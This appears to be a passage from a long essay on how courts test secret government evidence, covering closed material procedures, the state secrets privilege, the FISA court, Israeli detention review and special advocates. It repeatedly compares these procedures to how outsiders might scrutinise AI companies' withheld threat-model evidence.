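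The British government tried to avoid this rule when seven former Guantánamo detainees sued its security agencies. It wanted a closed material procedure, in which the court would consider evidence that the detainees and their own lawyers could not see. JUSTICE and Liberty argued that such a procedure would leave the court with no closed evidence to consider. For each secret document, the judge would have to decide whether the public interest favoured disclosure. If it did, the detainees should see the document, and if it did not, the court could not use it. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that judges could not adopt the procedure in an ordinary civil claim without Parliament's permission. Parliament gave that permission in 2013 and provided for special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue for the excluded party.

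### The state secrets privilege and an accident report

American courts have a similar rule, the state secrets privilege, whose modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The trial judge ordered the government to show the report to him alone so he could check whether it contained secrets. The government refused, so he treated its negligence as proved, an adverse inference of the kind the WTO's Appellate Body later approved.

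The Supreme Court reversed this by 6 votes to 3. It held that the head of a government department must claim the privilege formally, after considering the matter personally, and that the judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim. But if the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege holds however great the need, and the judge does not weigh the two as a British judge would. If the circumstances alone show the danger, the judge need not read the document. The Supreme Court accepted the claim in this case because the aircraft had been testing secret equipment and the widows could question the surviving crew instead. None of the judges who heard the case had read the report, and the widows then settled.

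In 2000 the daughter of one of the dead engineers found the report, by then declassified, through a website. It described an engine fire, mistakes by the crew, and missing heat shields that the Air Force had ordered to prevent such fires, but it gave no details of the secret equipment. The families went back to court and alleged fraud, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2005. It reasoned that the officials could have meant that facts about the B-29 itself, including its weaknesses, were worth protecting in the early Cold War.

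That reading is possible, so *Reynolds* doesn't prove a cover-up. But the government's claim passed a test that could hardly have exposed a false one. A judge who had read the report could at least have asked why an account of missing heat shields was a military secret, or whether the Air Force could remove the sensitive passages and hand over the rest.

The privilege can also end a lawsuit. The CIA seized Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, by mistake and held him in Afghanistan. His claim failed in 2007 because an American appeals court concluded that neither side could argue the case without state secrets. Five years later the European Court of Human Rights found Macedonia responsible for its part in his treatment. It held that other evidence, including flight records and a German investigation, established his account beyond reasonable doubt.

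### A form filled in the wrong way round

In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University who was on her way to a conference, because her name was on the American no-fly list. She left the country the next day, the government revoked her visa, and she could not return. She sued in 2006. Officials would neither confirm nor deny that she had been on the list, and in 2013 the government formally invoked the state secrets privilege. Attorney General Eric Holder told the court that the government was not doing so to conceal an administrative error.

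Ibrahim's listing was an administrative error. In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form that told him to tick the lists she should be kept off, and ticked the lists she should be put on. He learned of the mistake only in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. The trial judge, William Alsup, ruled for her in January 2014 and ordered the government to correct its records.

Holder's assurance may have been sincere. The government argued that if it told people whether they were on a watchlist, terrorists could find out which of their members it had noticed. This argument applies equally to someone listed by accident, so officials could make it without knowing why Ibrahim was on the list. A general reason for secrecy can hide a mistake even when nobody intends it to. A company that withholds all its biological test results as a matter of policy could be hiding a spreadsheet error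 without knowing it.

Alsup read secret material that Ibrahim could not see, but the mistake was discovered because her lawyers asked the agent about the form. A judge with only the government's file would have found a properly completed nomination and no sign that the agent had meant something else.

### The Apple ruling

A British tribunal examined a claim of secrecy much more closely in November 2026. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, had to decide whether the government could refuse to say if it had given Apple a "technical capability notice". Such a notice requires a company to maintain the technical means to help the authorities carry out warrants, and can require it to be able to remove encryption. The company may not reveal the notice without the government's permission.

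The *Washington Post* had reported the notice in February 2025. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read what they store in iCloud. Apple withdrew the feature from British users that month and challenged the government before the tribunal. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret and leave the hearing off the public list. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, rejected that position and let the public know who the parties were and what the case was about. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, only Apple and the Home Office received the full reasoning.

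The campaign group Privacy International then brought a separate claim with Liberty and two individuals. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after a change of circumstances, and Apple started a second in July 2026. By then American officials had discussed the matter openly, and newspapers had quoted British officials about it. The government still maintained that confirming the notice would damage national security. It relied on its policy to "neither confirm nor deny", which works only if officials apply it consistently. If they denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, their silence would show that a report was true.

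*Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) describes how the tribunal divided its September 2026 hearing into open, private and closed parts. Everyone attended the open part. The campaigners had to leave for the private part, and Apple also had to leave for the closed part, where only the government's side and Jason Beer, counsel to the tribunal, remained with the judges. Beer took his instructions from the judges, and in each restricted part he made arguments that supported whoever was excluded. The judges later issued open, private and closed judgments, and put the substance of their reasoning in the open one.

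The judges had no power to weigh the public's interest in the notice against the danger of confirming it, because one of the tribunal's rules forbids any disclosure that would harm national security. Judges must also normally accept the government's assessment of such harm unless it is irrational or otherwise legally flawed. In theory, this made Apple's task harder than it would have been under *Wiley*.

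But the respect that judges owe to such an assessment depends on their confidence in how officials prepared it. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) traces this condition to a 2025 case in which the Security Service, MI5, had given false evidence. MI5 had told judges that it had kept to its policy of silence about an informer, but one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that the man was an agent. The court held that a party relying on the policy must tell the judges about any arguable departure from it and say whether anyone authorised the departure.

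The government's evidence in the Apple case was thin. Its main witness statement dated from the first hearing, in 2025. The Home Office told the tribunal that leak inquiries had not identified any government source for the newspaper stories, but gave no details. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the government also offered no assessment that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any damage. It had predicted harm from those disclosures too, so checking whether that harm had occurred was an obvious way to test its new prediction.

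The judges compared the government's claim with its conduct. They inferred that officials had briefed *The Times* and the *Financial Times* about the notice, and that ministers, senior officials or political advisers had authorised this. The government had also let Apple brief senior members of the American administration. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judges' observation that anyone could get the answer by asking Google's chatbot. They considered the gap between strong suspicion and official confirmation "a distinction without a difference" in this case. *Tribunal Rules Apple Notice Cannot Stay Secret* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that they gave the government's assessment no significant weight even after hearing the closed evidence.

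The tribunal therefore ruled that the parties could publicly confirm that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice, and confirmed it in the judgment. It did not release the notice. The judges accepted that publishing all the material would damage national security, and put off deciding which details could come out. They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The full hearing should be in the first half of 2027. The tribunal can decide two of Apple's five grounds entirely in public: whether the power covers interception outside the United Kingdom, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

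Keenan and Basri describe this as the first time a British court or tribunal has confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. In earlier cases the tribunal had often worked from "assumed facts". It supposed that an alleged programme existed, heard public argument about whether such a programme would be lawful, and then applied the answer to the real facts in private. Legislators could use the same method on a hazardous threat model. They could debate in public what rules would be justified if an AI system gave a novice a certain amount of help, and let people who can see the evidence judge whether it does.

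Other bodies have accepted secrecy about facts that were just as widely known. In February 2026 Britain's information regulator let the Home Office refuse to confirm or deny that it held information about the same Apple notice, as ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records. The regulator applied an exemption that covers information connected with the security agencies and does not require proof of harm. In 2022 the US Supreme Court let the American government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a secret prison in Poland, although the European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA had run one there. The Supreme Court reasoned that official confirmation could make foreign intelligence services less willing to trust the CIA, even if it told the public nothing new.

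The government lost the Apple case largely because of its own conduct, and the judges could see the problem without expertise in encryption. Outsiders can similarly check whether an AI company's executives describe a withheld result to journalists or investors when the news is flattering. If they do, the company will find it hard to argue that describing the result at all is dangerous. The details may still be hazardous, as the tribunal accepted in Apple's case.

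### A court that usually hears one side

In most of these cases, the judge was deciding what to keep secret, and somebody opposed the government. Congress created the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents, and its judges have to decide what secret evidence proves. A judge reads the government's application and usually hears only the government's lawyers, because a target cannot argue against a wiretap without learning about it.

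The court refused only about a dozen of the roughly 34,000 applications it received from 1979 to 2012. An outsider can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether the applications were very good or the judges very lenient. If one application in ten was unsound, the judges refused fewer than 4 in every 1,000 unsound ones. If they refused 80% of the unsound ones, at most about one application in 2,300 was unsound. The refusal count also leaves out changes that judges obtain before they approve an application. The court reported that about a quarter of applications changed substantially in this way over three months in 2013.

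Later investigations show more of what the judges missed. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. The judges had approved all four. Among other things, the FBI had left out that Page had previously given the CIA information about his Russian contacts, and this omission made the contacts look more suspicious than they were. A judge who can spot contradictions in an application still can't tell from reading it that a fact has been left out.

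The inspector general then examined 29 other applications. The Justice Department and the FBI eventually acknowledged 209 errors in them but considered only four material, so most of the errors probably didn't affect the result. Still, they were discovered because auditors compared the applications with the FBI's underlying files, which the judges don't ordinarily see.

One-sided hearings can also weaken a court's legal reasoning. From 2006, more than a dozen judges on the surveillance court signed orders authorising the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The court set out its legal reasoning in full only in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked one of the orders. In 2015 an appeals court in New York heard lawyers on both sides and ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. A lower court had also heard both sides but upheld the programme,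 so hearing both sides doesn't guarantee a particular ruling. But the surveillance court had gone seven years without having to answer the best arguments against the programme.

Congress responded in 2015 by creating a panel of outside advisers. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge decides that would be inappropriate. In 2018 advisers criticised the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans. The judge found the rules inadequate, an appeal court partly agreed the next year, and the FBI had to change them. But the advisers mostly argue about law and policy. In a routine application like the ones for Page, there is usually nobody to question whether the facts are true.

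The public may not even learn how the court ruled. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accused the Trump administration in October 2026 of breaking the law to keep secret a ruling against it. If the government can delay unfavorable rulings and publish favorable ones, outsiders can't use the published rulings to judge how demanding the court is.

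### Israel's active judges

Israeli law allows the authorities to detain people they consider dangerous without a criminal trial. When a detainee challenges the detention order, the judge may read intelligence that the detainee and the defence lawyer can't see. Because they can't contest it themselves, the judge is expected to do more of that work by questioning the security officials who produced it, asking how they know what they say they know, and pressing them to release whatever they safely can. *Secret Evidence and the Due Process of Terrorist Detentions* (Barak-Erez and Waxman, 2009) calls this the "judicial management" model and treats the special advocate, used in Britain and Canada, as the main alternative.

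A judge who reads the secret file alone works more like judges in continental Europe, who often lead the questioning, than like British and American judges, who mostly listen to two opposing sides. An active judge has some advantages over an outside lawyer. Officials can't easily brush off the person who will decide the case, and a judge who sees many files from the same agency can learn which kinds of source tend to be wrong.

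The legal scholar Shiri Krebs studied 322 detention cases that Israel's Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2010, and found none in which the court ordered a release or rejected the secret evidence. Some detainees did better through informal bargaining, because judges could hint that a detention order should be shortened and the authorities could agree without formally losing. The case for detention may also have been stronger than average in these cases, since lower courts had already reviewed them. Even so, the complete lack of such rulings makes it unlikely that judges regularly find serious flaws in the file.

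One explanation is that the judge has to act as both opposing lawyer and judge, and the two roles are incompatible. Opposing lawyers are supposed to look for the innocent explanation whether or not they believe it. A judge who does this conscientiously must then decide whether their own argument was any good, without having heard anyone else make it. The judge also can't ask the detainee whether he had a harmless reason to be at a certain house on a certain night without revealing what the informer said.

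Barak-Erez and Waxman argue that no such procedure can be judged apart from the court that uses it. The countries they compare all require the government to tell a suspect at least the core of the case. The active judge is meant to supplement this disclosure. They warn that both the Israeli and the British models could weaken disclosure, presumably because a court that trusts its own examination of the file may see less need to tell the suspect what is in it.

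### The classified filings in the TikTok case

In 2024, American courts declined to rely on secret evidence about a technology company. That April, after members received classified briefings, Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The House committee responsible for the bill had held a closed hearing and approved it 50 to 0 the same day.

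When TikTok challenged the law, the government gave classified evidence to the appeals court in Washington but let TikTok and its lawyers see only redacted public versions. TikTok objected. The court upheld the law in December 2024 on the public record alone, so it did not have to decide whether it could use the secret filings. In January 2025 the Supreme Court also upheld the law without relying on the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad his colleagues had left it out, because secret evidence in court raises obvious constitutional concerns.

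Outsiders could examine everything the judges said they had relied on. In the public record, the government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had forced TikTok to manipulate what Americans saw, although it said that ByteDance had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands. The Supreme Court relied mainly on the other justification for the law, that TikTok collected data about some 170 million American users and China could obtain it.

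It is less clear whether the judges tested the threat itself. They gave substantial weight to Congress's prediction about what China might do, and some members of Congress had formed their views in classified briefings. Secret evidence could therefore still affect the outcome indirectly, because courts owe deference to the legislators who had seen it. The same could happen with a law on AI. A company or an agency could brief a committee in private, the committee could vote for restrictions, and a court could later defer to the committee's judgement without anyone having cross-examined the people who gave the briefing.

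### Independence without expertise

A judge has two advantages over almost any reviewer an AI company might hire. The holder of the evidence can't dismiss the judge for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, and the judge can impose consequences for a refusal or a false statement. In 2009 the government told the surveillance court that the National Security Agency had been breaking the rules for its telephone database. Judge Reggie Walton then barred the agency's analysts from searching the records without the court's case-by-case approval, except in emergencies, and kept the restriction in place for months. A retired judge whom a company invited to read its threat model would have the experience but not this power, and could only complain or resign if some of the file were missing.

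But Walton learned of the violations because the government reported them. He later acknowledged that his court had to rely on information from the government and could not investigate breaches itself. The agency explained the violations by saying that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked technically. A judge reading the agency's description of that system probably could not have understood it better.

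Judges also have good reasons to defer. If they wrongly keep something secret, the harm falls mostly on the excluded party and few people will ever find out, whereas if they wrongly release it, an informer may die and everyone will know whose decision it was. They also know they have less experience than intelligence officers in predicting what an enemy could do with a fact. In the Apple case they did not defer, because the government's own behaviour contradicted its claim, but they would have much less to work with if the holder of the evidence were careful and leaked nothing.

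A judge could still settle some disputes about a hazardous threat model, such as whether the file exists, whether a public summary of it is fair, whether the supposedly secret steps are already in print, and whether the holder has described them to friendly audiences. A judge could also have asked Anthropic in 2023 whether its testers had a control group, which was one of 1a3orn's questions. But if a biologist claims in the file that a novice could get past a certain step in making a virus, a judge reading it alone has no good way to tell whether that is true. The judge is also unlikely to think of the objection that another virologist would quickly raise.

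## Special advocates, who see what their client cannot

When a judge reads a secret file alone, nobody is there to challenge the officials who wrote it. Britain and Canada therefore let a special advocate read the file too and argue against the government on behalf of the person who cannot see it. Special advocates can contest the secrecy of each document and cross-examine witnesses in closed hearings, but once they have read the file, they can barely speak to the person they are defending.

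### From a deportation case to the civil courts

Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, spent more than six years in detention while the British government tried to deport him to India as a danger to national security. An advisory panel reviewed his case, but the Home Secretary could ignore its advice. Chahal received only an outline of the allegations and could not have a lawyer at the hearing. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was not review by a court. It thought Britain could be fairer and still protect its sources. It pointed to Canada, where it understood that a security-cleared lawyer cross-examined witnesses while the person concerned was kept out of the hearing.

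The judges had partly misunderstood the Canadian system, in which these lawyers worked for a committee that oversaw the intelligence service, not for a court. The lawyers could also question the person again after reading the secret file, as long as they revealed no secrets. Britain adopted the use of cleared lawyers but did not give them this freedom. In 1997 Parliament created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) to hear deportation cases like Chahal's, and special advocates began work there.

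After the attacks of September 2001, ministers gained the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, subject to an appeal to SIAC. The High Court judge Martin Chamberlain (2026) recounts in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* that some detainees did not trust their special advocates and refused to take part. The government's senior law officers chose the advocates and also gave legal advice to the ministers responsible for the detentions. In 2005 a House of Commons committee recommended letting excluded people choose from a list of cleared lawyers, and almost all excluded people have since chosen their own advocate this way. In 2006 the government set up a Special Advocates' Support Office to handle the advocates' paperwork and secure files.

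Parliament extended closed material procedures to several other kinds of terrorism case. Ministers asked Parliament to add ordinary civil claims after they lost *Al Rawi* (2011), the former Guantánamo detainees' case. They said the choice was "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all". The UK Government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, sets out their reasoning. If the government's defence depended on documents withheld under public interest immunity, it might have to settle, sometimes for large sums, and nobody would find out whether the allegations were true. Claimants could also suffer, because the same rule might hide proof that officials had behaved disgracefully.

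In the House of Lords' *Legislative Scrutiny*, its report on the bill, Parliament's joint human rights committee complained that ministers still could not say how many pending claims depended on secret material. It saw no proof that a significant and growing number of cases could not be decided in any other way. Parliament still passed the bill as the Justice and Security Act in 2013.

The Act gave the government less reason to limit what it withheld, because the government could now keep a document closed and still use it to win a case. If an AI developer could rely on private test results in the same way, the public would depend much more on whoever examined them.

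### A case from start to finish

Abu Faraj al-Libi has been at Guantánamo Bay for about 20 years. He is suing the British government, alleging that its intelligence agencies sent questions for his interrogators to ask while the CIA was torturing him in secret prisons. His claim is still in progress, and Chamberlain's judgment describes in unusual detail how such a case works.

The government first asks the court for a declaration that closed material may form part of the case. The judge must decide, among other things, whether the declaration would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. Al-Libi's lawyers agreed to the declaration, which the court granted in June 2024. A claimant may want a declaration because it lets the judge read documents that public interest immunity would otherwise exclude, some of which may support the claim.

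The excluded person then nominates special advocates. Al-Libi chose Tim Buley and Rachel Toney. Before an appointment, officials run a "taint check" to see whether the lawyer might accidentally reveal something learned in earlier cases to the new client. Ouseley thought this check need not be automatic, but in *Closed material procedure* (2024), its response to his review, the UK Government insisted on one for every appointment. The special advocate represents the excluded person's interests but is not responsible to that person and does not take instructions in the ordinary sense.

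Until the closed material arrives, the special advocate can talk freely with the client and with the client's ordinary lawyers, known as open representatives. This is the client's chance to give explanations and suggest witnesses. Al-Libi knows what he is alleging, but someone facing deportation may know only that an official considers him dangerous, so he has to guess which parts of his life need explaining. Lord Bingham, then Britain's senior law lord, said in a 2005 parole case that a special advocate in this position would be "taking blind shots at a hidden target".

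Officials deliver the closed files to a safe in the advocate's chambers, where the advocate also keeps a secure laptop for notes. From then on, the advocate needs permission to discuss the case with the client or the open representatives, though they can still write to the advocate. To ask the client a question, the advocate can apply to the court or, under an informal arrangement from 2016, send the question to the government's lawyers, who may approve it without involving a judge. Either way, the government may learn the question, and from it which part of its case the advocate thinks is weak. Some messages can go through a confidential channel, which the UK Government agreed in 2024 to formalise.

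The advocate next looks through the closed material for passages that could safely be given to the client, in full or as a gist, and argues for their disclosure. The advocate might show that a supposed secret is already in a newspaper. Under the 2013 Act, the judge must keep secret anything whose disclosure would damage national security, however much the client needs it. If the judge orders disclosure and the government still refuses, the judge can stop it from relying on the material or make it concede the point.

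In al-Libi's case the argument began earlier, over how thoroughly the agencies had to search their own records. Toney had been a special advocate for Abu Zubaydah, another Guantánamo prisoner with a similar claim, and knew what the agencies had searched for and disclosed in that case. She argued in closed hearings that they should start from those searches and disclosures, and in December 2025 Chamberlain ruled in her favour. A special advocate can therefore challenge omissions from a file, like those the American surveillance judges could not see when they approved the wiretaps on Carter Page.

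At the main closed hearing, the special advocate cross-examines the government's witnesses and may call others. The usual witness is an intelligence officer who explains the agency's assessment and may never have met the people who supplied the information. The advocate can ask how the agency knows something, whether two reports come from the same source, and what innocent explanations the agency considered. The judge then writes an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one that the excluded person cannot read, so that person can lose the case without learning the decisive reason.

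The excluded party may not know there is a hearing. In 2025 special advocates argued two sets of appeals about the British government's policy on relocating people affected by a leak of data about Afghans. Doughty Street Chambers' *Secret Court of Appeal judgment addressing the Afghan data leak* (2025) explains that neither the appellants nor their lawyers knew about the hearing, because the leak was still secret.

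### Canada's version

Canada had meanwhile abandoned the system that the European court admired. By 2002, a Federal Court judge read the secret evidence alone whenever ministers certified a foreigner as a security threat. Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan living in Montreal, challenged this scheme, and Canada's Supreme Court struck it down in 2007. The court gave Parliament a year to replace it, and Parliament introduced special advocates in February 2008.

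Their powers resemble those of the British advocates. They can dispute the government's claims of secrecy, challenge the reliability of its evidence and cross-examine its witnesses, and a judge can grant them other powers if needed. The judge appoints them, normally choosing the person the excluded party picks from an official list. As in Britain, they can speak freely with the excluded party until they read the secret material, after which they need permission.

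The Canadian advocates could at first read more. In 2008, in a second ruling in Charkaoui's case, the Supreme Court held that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) had to keep its original notes, which it had been destroying once it had written a report from them. The court also held that the judge and the special advocates should receive what CSIS held about the person, including material the ministers did not plan to use. An advocate who gets only a summary can test whether it is consistent, but needs the notes to check its accuracy. Parliament narrowed this access in 2015 by allowing judges to excuse the government from handing over some of the unused material.

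The Supreme Court upheld the new system in *Harkat* (2014). Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian whom Canada accused of links to Islamist terrorism, argued in part that the restrictions on communication made his hearing unfair. The court answered that judges should be generous in permitting communication and refuse only if the government shows a real, rather than speculative, risk that secrets will get out. But it also said that special advocates should be able to question CSIS's informants only as a last resort.

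Three of the five certificates that the Canadian government issued under the new law in February 2008 eventually failed. In Israel's Supreme Court, by contrast, Krebs found no releases in 322 cases. Five cases are too few to show that the advocates caused this difference, but the way Charkaoui's certificate failed in 2009 suggests that they had an effect. The judge ordered the government to disclose more of its evidence, the government withdrew the evidence instead, and what remained could not support the certificate.

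### What the advocates have found

Special advocates had one of their first successes in Britain in 2004, when a Libyan known as M won his appeal against indefinite detention. SIAC found that the government had no reasonable grounds for suspecting him of links to al-Qaeda. When the government appealed, the Court of Appeal read the transcripts of the closed hearings and praised the special advocates' role. M's case shows that advocates could defeat the government, but he was the only person to win such an appeal.

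In 2006 a special advocate, Andrew Nicol, discovered that the government had given inconsistent accounts of a false passport in two cases, those of an Algerian known as MK and of Abu Doha. He noticed because he happened to be acting in both. Each account was plausible by itself, and neither MK nor Abu Doha could have pointed out the contradiction, because neither saw the closed evidence in the other's case.

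Such luck is not very likely. If each case had two special advocates chosen at random from a pool of 25, two cases would share at least one advocate only about 16% of the time. Specialisation and repeat nominations make an overlap more likely, but the taint check may make it less likely, because it treats an advocate's memory of earlier secrets as a risk, and that kind of memory exposed the two passport stories.

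Chamberlain confirms that special advocates have used their knowledge of one case to catch the government breaking its disclosure duties in another. He held in June 2026 that advocates must get consent or a judge's permission before using closed documents from an earlier case, but said he did not want to stop them from exposing such breaches.

The most serious problem in the Canadian cases emerged in 2009 and concerned lie-detector tests. CSIS told the court hearing Harkat's case that it had failed to disclose an examiner's finding that one of its informants had answered untruthfully in such a test. The judge, Simon Noël, had until then protected informants' files from the special advocates, but he now ordered CSIS to show them this informant's file. He accepted that the officials had not meant to deceive him, and later upheld the certificate on the evidence as a whole.

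CSIS then admitted that it had also misinformed the court about polygraph tests in the case of Hassan Almrei, a Syrian. Judge Richard Mosley quashed Almrei's certificate in December 2009 and found that the government had breached its duty of candour by failing to review its own files properly. Polygraphs are poor lie detectors, so the results revealed less about whether the informants were lying than about how carefully CSIS had described its sources to judges who had to rely on its word. The government's side, rather than the special advocates, revealed the omission in Harkat's case. But the advocates could use the file once they had it, and a judge reading alone would have had to work through it without their help.

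Special advocates can also miss a plain falsehood. MI5 gave false evidence that it had kept its policy of silence about an informer. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Beth v Security Service* (2025) quotes a 2025 High Court ruling that this evidence misled the special advocates, two courts and the commissioner who oversees the agencies. The advocates had no way to know what an MI5 officer had said on the telephone. The BBC knew because its journalist had been on the call, and Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the BBC produced recordings and notes that contradicted MI5.

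The special advocates became useful again once the BBC had exposed the lie. MI5 commissioned an external review to explain what had gone wrong, and the court at first had only the open version. The BBC's *MI5 neo-Nazi spy* reports that the judge asked for the closed version after a request from the special advocates, and later ordered MI5 to hand over its internal investigation and interview notes. An excluded party with its own evidence can give an advocate something to compare with the secret file. For a threat model, that evidence might be a skeptic's experiment or a record of what a company told its investors.

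### The advocates' own complaints

Some of the strongest critics of closed material procedures are special advocates. In 2011, 57 of the 69 then serving signed a response to the government's plan to extend the procedures to civil claims. They argued that the procedures were inherently unfair and disputed the government's assurance that they worked well.

The special advocates' main complaint was that they could not take instructions from the client on what they had read. They could ask permission to put a question to the client, but a question specific enough to be useful would usually reveal the secret. If an informer reported seeing the client at a particular flat in March, the advocate can't ask where he was in March without hinting at the allegation. Advocates therefore rarely asked to communicate with clients, except about procedural matters.

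Special advocates also had no practical means of calling expert witnesses. The rules have allowed them to call evidence since 2007, but an expert needs security clearance before reading the file, and many people with both clearance and relevant knowledge have worked for the government. Without one, a barrister may notice that an intelligence assessment contradicts itself but be unable to tell whether an intercepted phrase is a code word or ordinary Algerian slang.

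The advocates also complained about late disclosure. The government often delivered closed material shortly before a hearing, or in instalments, and agreed to make some of it open only after the advocates had objected. By then, the client might have little time to respond. Judges could also admit second-hand or third-hand reports, which the advocates could not trace to the person who first made the claim.

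In an argument about AI, some of these weaknesses would matter less and others more. A detainee's best answer is often a fact about his own life, which he can give only if he knows the allegation, whereas a skeptic's best objections to a threat model are usually general enough to write down in advance. 1a3orn could have given an advocate the substitution and blocker principles and the question about a control group without knowing anything in Anthropic's file. The ban on communication would still stop the advocate from going back to the skeptic to ask whether the company's answer was any good. The lack of experts would probably do more damage than in a deportation case, because a lawyer is much less able to judge a laboratory method than a witness's story.

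### The Ouseley review and the refusal to take new cases

The 2013 Act required the government to appoint somebody to review the new civil procedure as soon as reasonably practicable after June 2018. The leading special advocate Angus McCullough (2024) recounts in *Washed-up* that the government commissioned the review more than two and a half years late, took about a year to publish it and then took another year and a half to reply.

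Ouseley had first-hand experience of the subject, having chaired SIAC from 2003 to 2006, according to his biography in the UK Government's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*. His terms of reference covered how the civil procedure worked in practice and excluded whether Parliament should have created it. In its response, the UK Government said he had found that the procedure was meeting its aims and operating broadly as Parliament had intended, and that most of the fears members of Parliament had expressed had not come true. These findings do not answer the advocates' objection that the procedure is unfair even when it works as intended.

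Ouseley also made 20 recommendations, many of which supported the advocates' practical complaints. He wanted them to be able to file their own closed statements of the client's case, so they could raise points that arise only from the secret documents. He called for better staffing and training, and for urgent action on resources in Northern Ireland. He also recommended that, in Northern Ireland, the government give the advocates its closed witness statements well before a hearing, so they would have time to press for more disclosure and then ask the client about whatever became open.

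Ten of the recommendations proposed changes to the rules of court, and the government agreed to pursue six. It accepted the closed statements of case but rejected the change on witness statements in Northern Ireland, saying that civil cases there did not generally involve exchanging them and that the need arose too seldom. It also refused to let special advocates attend settlement talks to explain privately to the government how they saw the closed evidence. It argued that these talks usually concern the open case and take place in rooms that are not secure enough for people who know secret information.

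The longest-running dispute was over past closed judgments. Lawyers on both sides need to know how judges have ruled on secret evidence before, but many had to rely on colleagues' memories. Ouseley recommended a searchable database of summaries, and the government promised both that and a database of the full judgments. The summaries would record points of law but not necessarily the facts, so they would not have exposed the two passport stories. The full judgments might have, if a judge had recorded the relevant detail and another advocate had thought to search for it.

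By the time the government replied, many special advocates had lost patience. In *Secret Justice*, McCullough (2024) reported that 25 of them, including 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers), had written to the Attorney General on 15 April 2024 to say that they could not in good professional conscience accept new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects. The 25 were most of the special advocates then practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg pointed out that a recent court order in the case of a former civil servant might have no effect if no advocate could be found.

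The UK Government published its response six weeks later, on the last day before Parliament dissolved for a general election. It had not consulted the special advocates, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2024), and on 1 July almost everyone on the list wrote to express disappointment. Special advocates have taken new cases since then, so the refusal did not stop the system permanently. But the government cannot use closed material at a contested hearing until a special advocate is in place, so a collective refusal can prevent it from using its secret evidence. Reviewers whom an AI company hires one at a time would find it harder to apply such pressure, because the company could look for someone less demanding.

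### The officials who opened the safe

In January 2026, government staff removed papers that Toney, a special advocate, was using against the government. The papers came from Abu Zubaydah's claim, which had settled in July 2025. Toney had twice asked for someone to collect them, but nobody came. She then used them to argue for wider searches on al-Libi's behalf. The government's lawyers could see that she was doing so and did not object in court.

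After Toney's success in December, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) pressed for the files. She wanted to keep them until a hearing in February and said she might ask the judge for permission. Lawyers at the intelligence agencies discussed reporting her to her vetting officer, her professional regulator or the Attorney General. On 20 January a security officer from the Government Legal Department, which represents the government in court, emailed her to say that staff would collect everything that day. She replied 23 minutes later, asking them to come later in the week and refusing to let them take her own notes. The officer had already left and did not see the message.

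The group that opened Toney's safe included someone from the Support Office and someone from the legal team opposing her client. They took the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. They also removed papers from her separate work as counsel to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, then put them back. Three days later, she could read her notes only with security officers in the room. One security officer maintained that anything she wrote from secret material belonged to the department.

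Chamberlain ordered the return of the files in February, with the government's consent. He later found that MI6 had not acted for an improper purpose and that nobody on the government's side had read the papers, which were in tamper-proof bags. But he rejected any suggestion of misconduct by Toney, which the government withdrew only during the hearing in March. He called the presence of the opposing team "glaringly inappropriate" and thought the Support Office should have resisted the plan. The head of the government's legal service apologised, and officials are writing new rules for handling advocates' papers.

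The Supreme Court had considered the Support Office's independence in 2011. The office's staff worked for the same department as the government's lawyers, but the court decided that an internal barrier separated them well enough. Lord Mance, one of the judges, expected any breach of that barrier to be discovered at once. This one was, but only because it was so visible. A special advocate whose notes are on the government's computers has to trust the government not to look at them. An evaluator who reads an AI company's secret evidence on the company's own laptop would have to trust the company in the same way.

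### Secret evidence about Palestine Action

The best-known recent use of the procedure concerns Palestine Action, a group that has damaged the premises of defence companies it links to Israel. In July 2025 the Home Secretary banned it as a terrorist organisation, which made it a crime to belong to the group or invite support for it. Huda Ammori, a co-founder, challenged the ban in court. The High Court's *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026) lists three special advocates who acted for her, including Buley and Jesse Nicholls. Nicholls later argued al-Libi's open case over the search of Toney's safe, so the same few barristers appear in many of these disputes.

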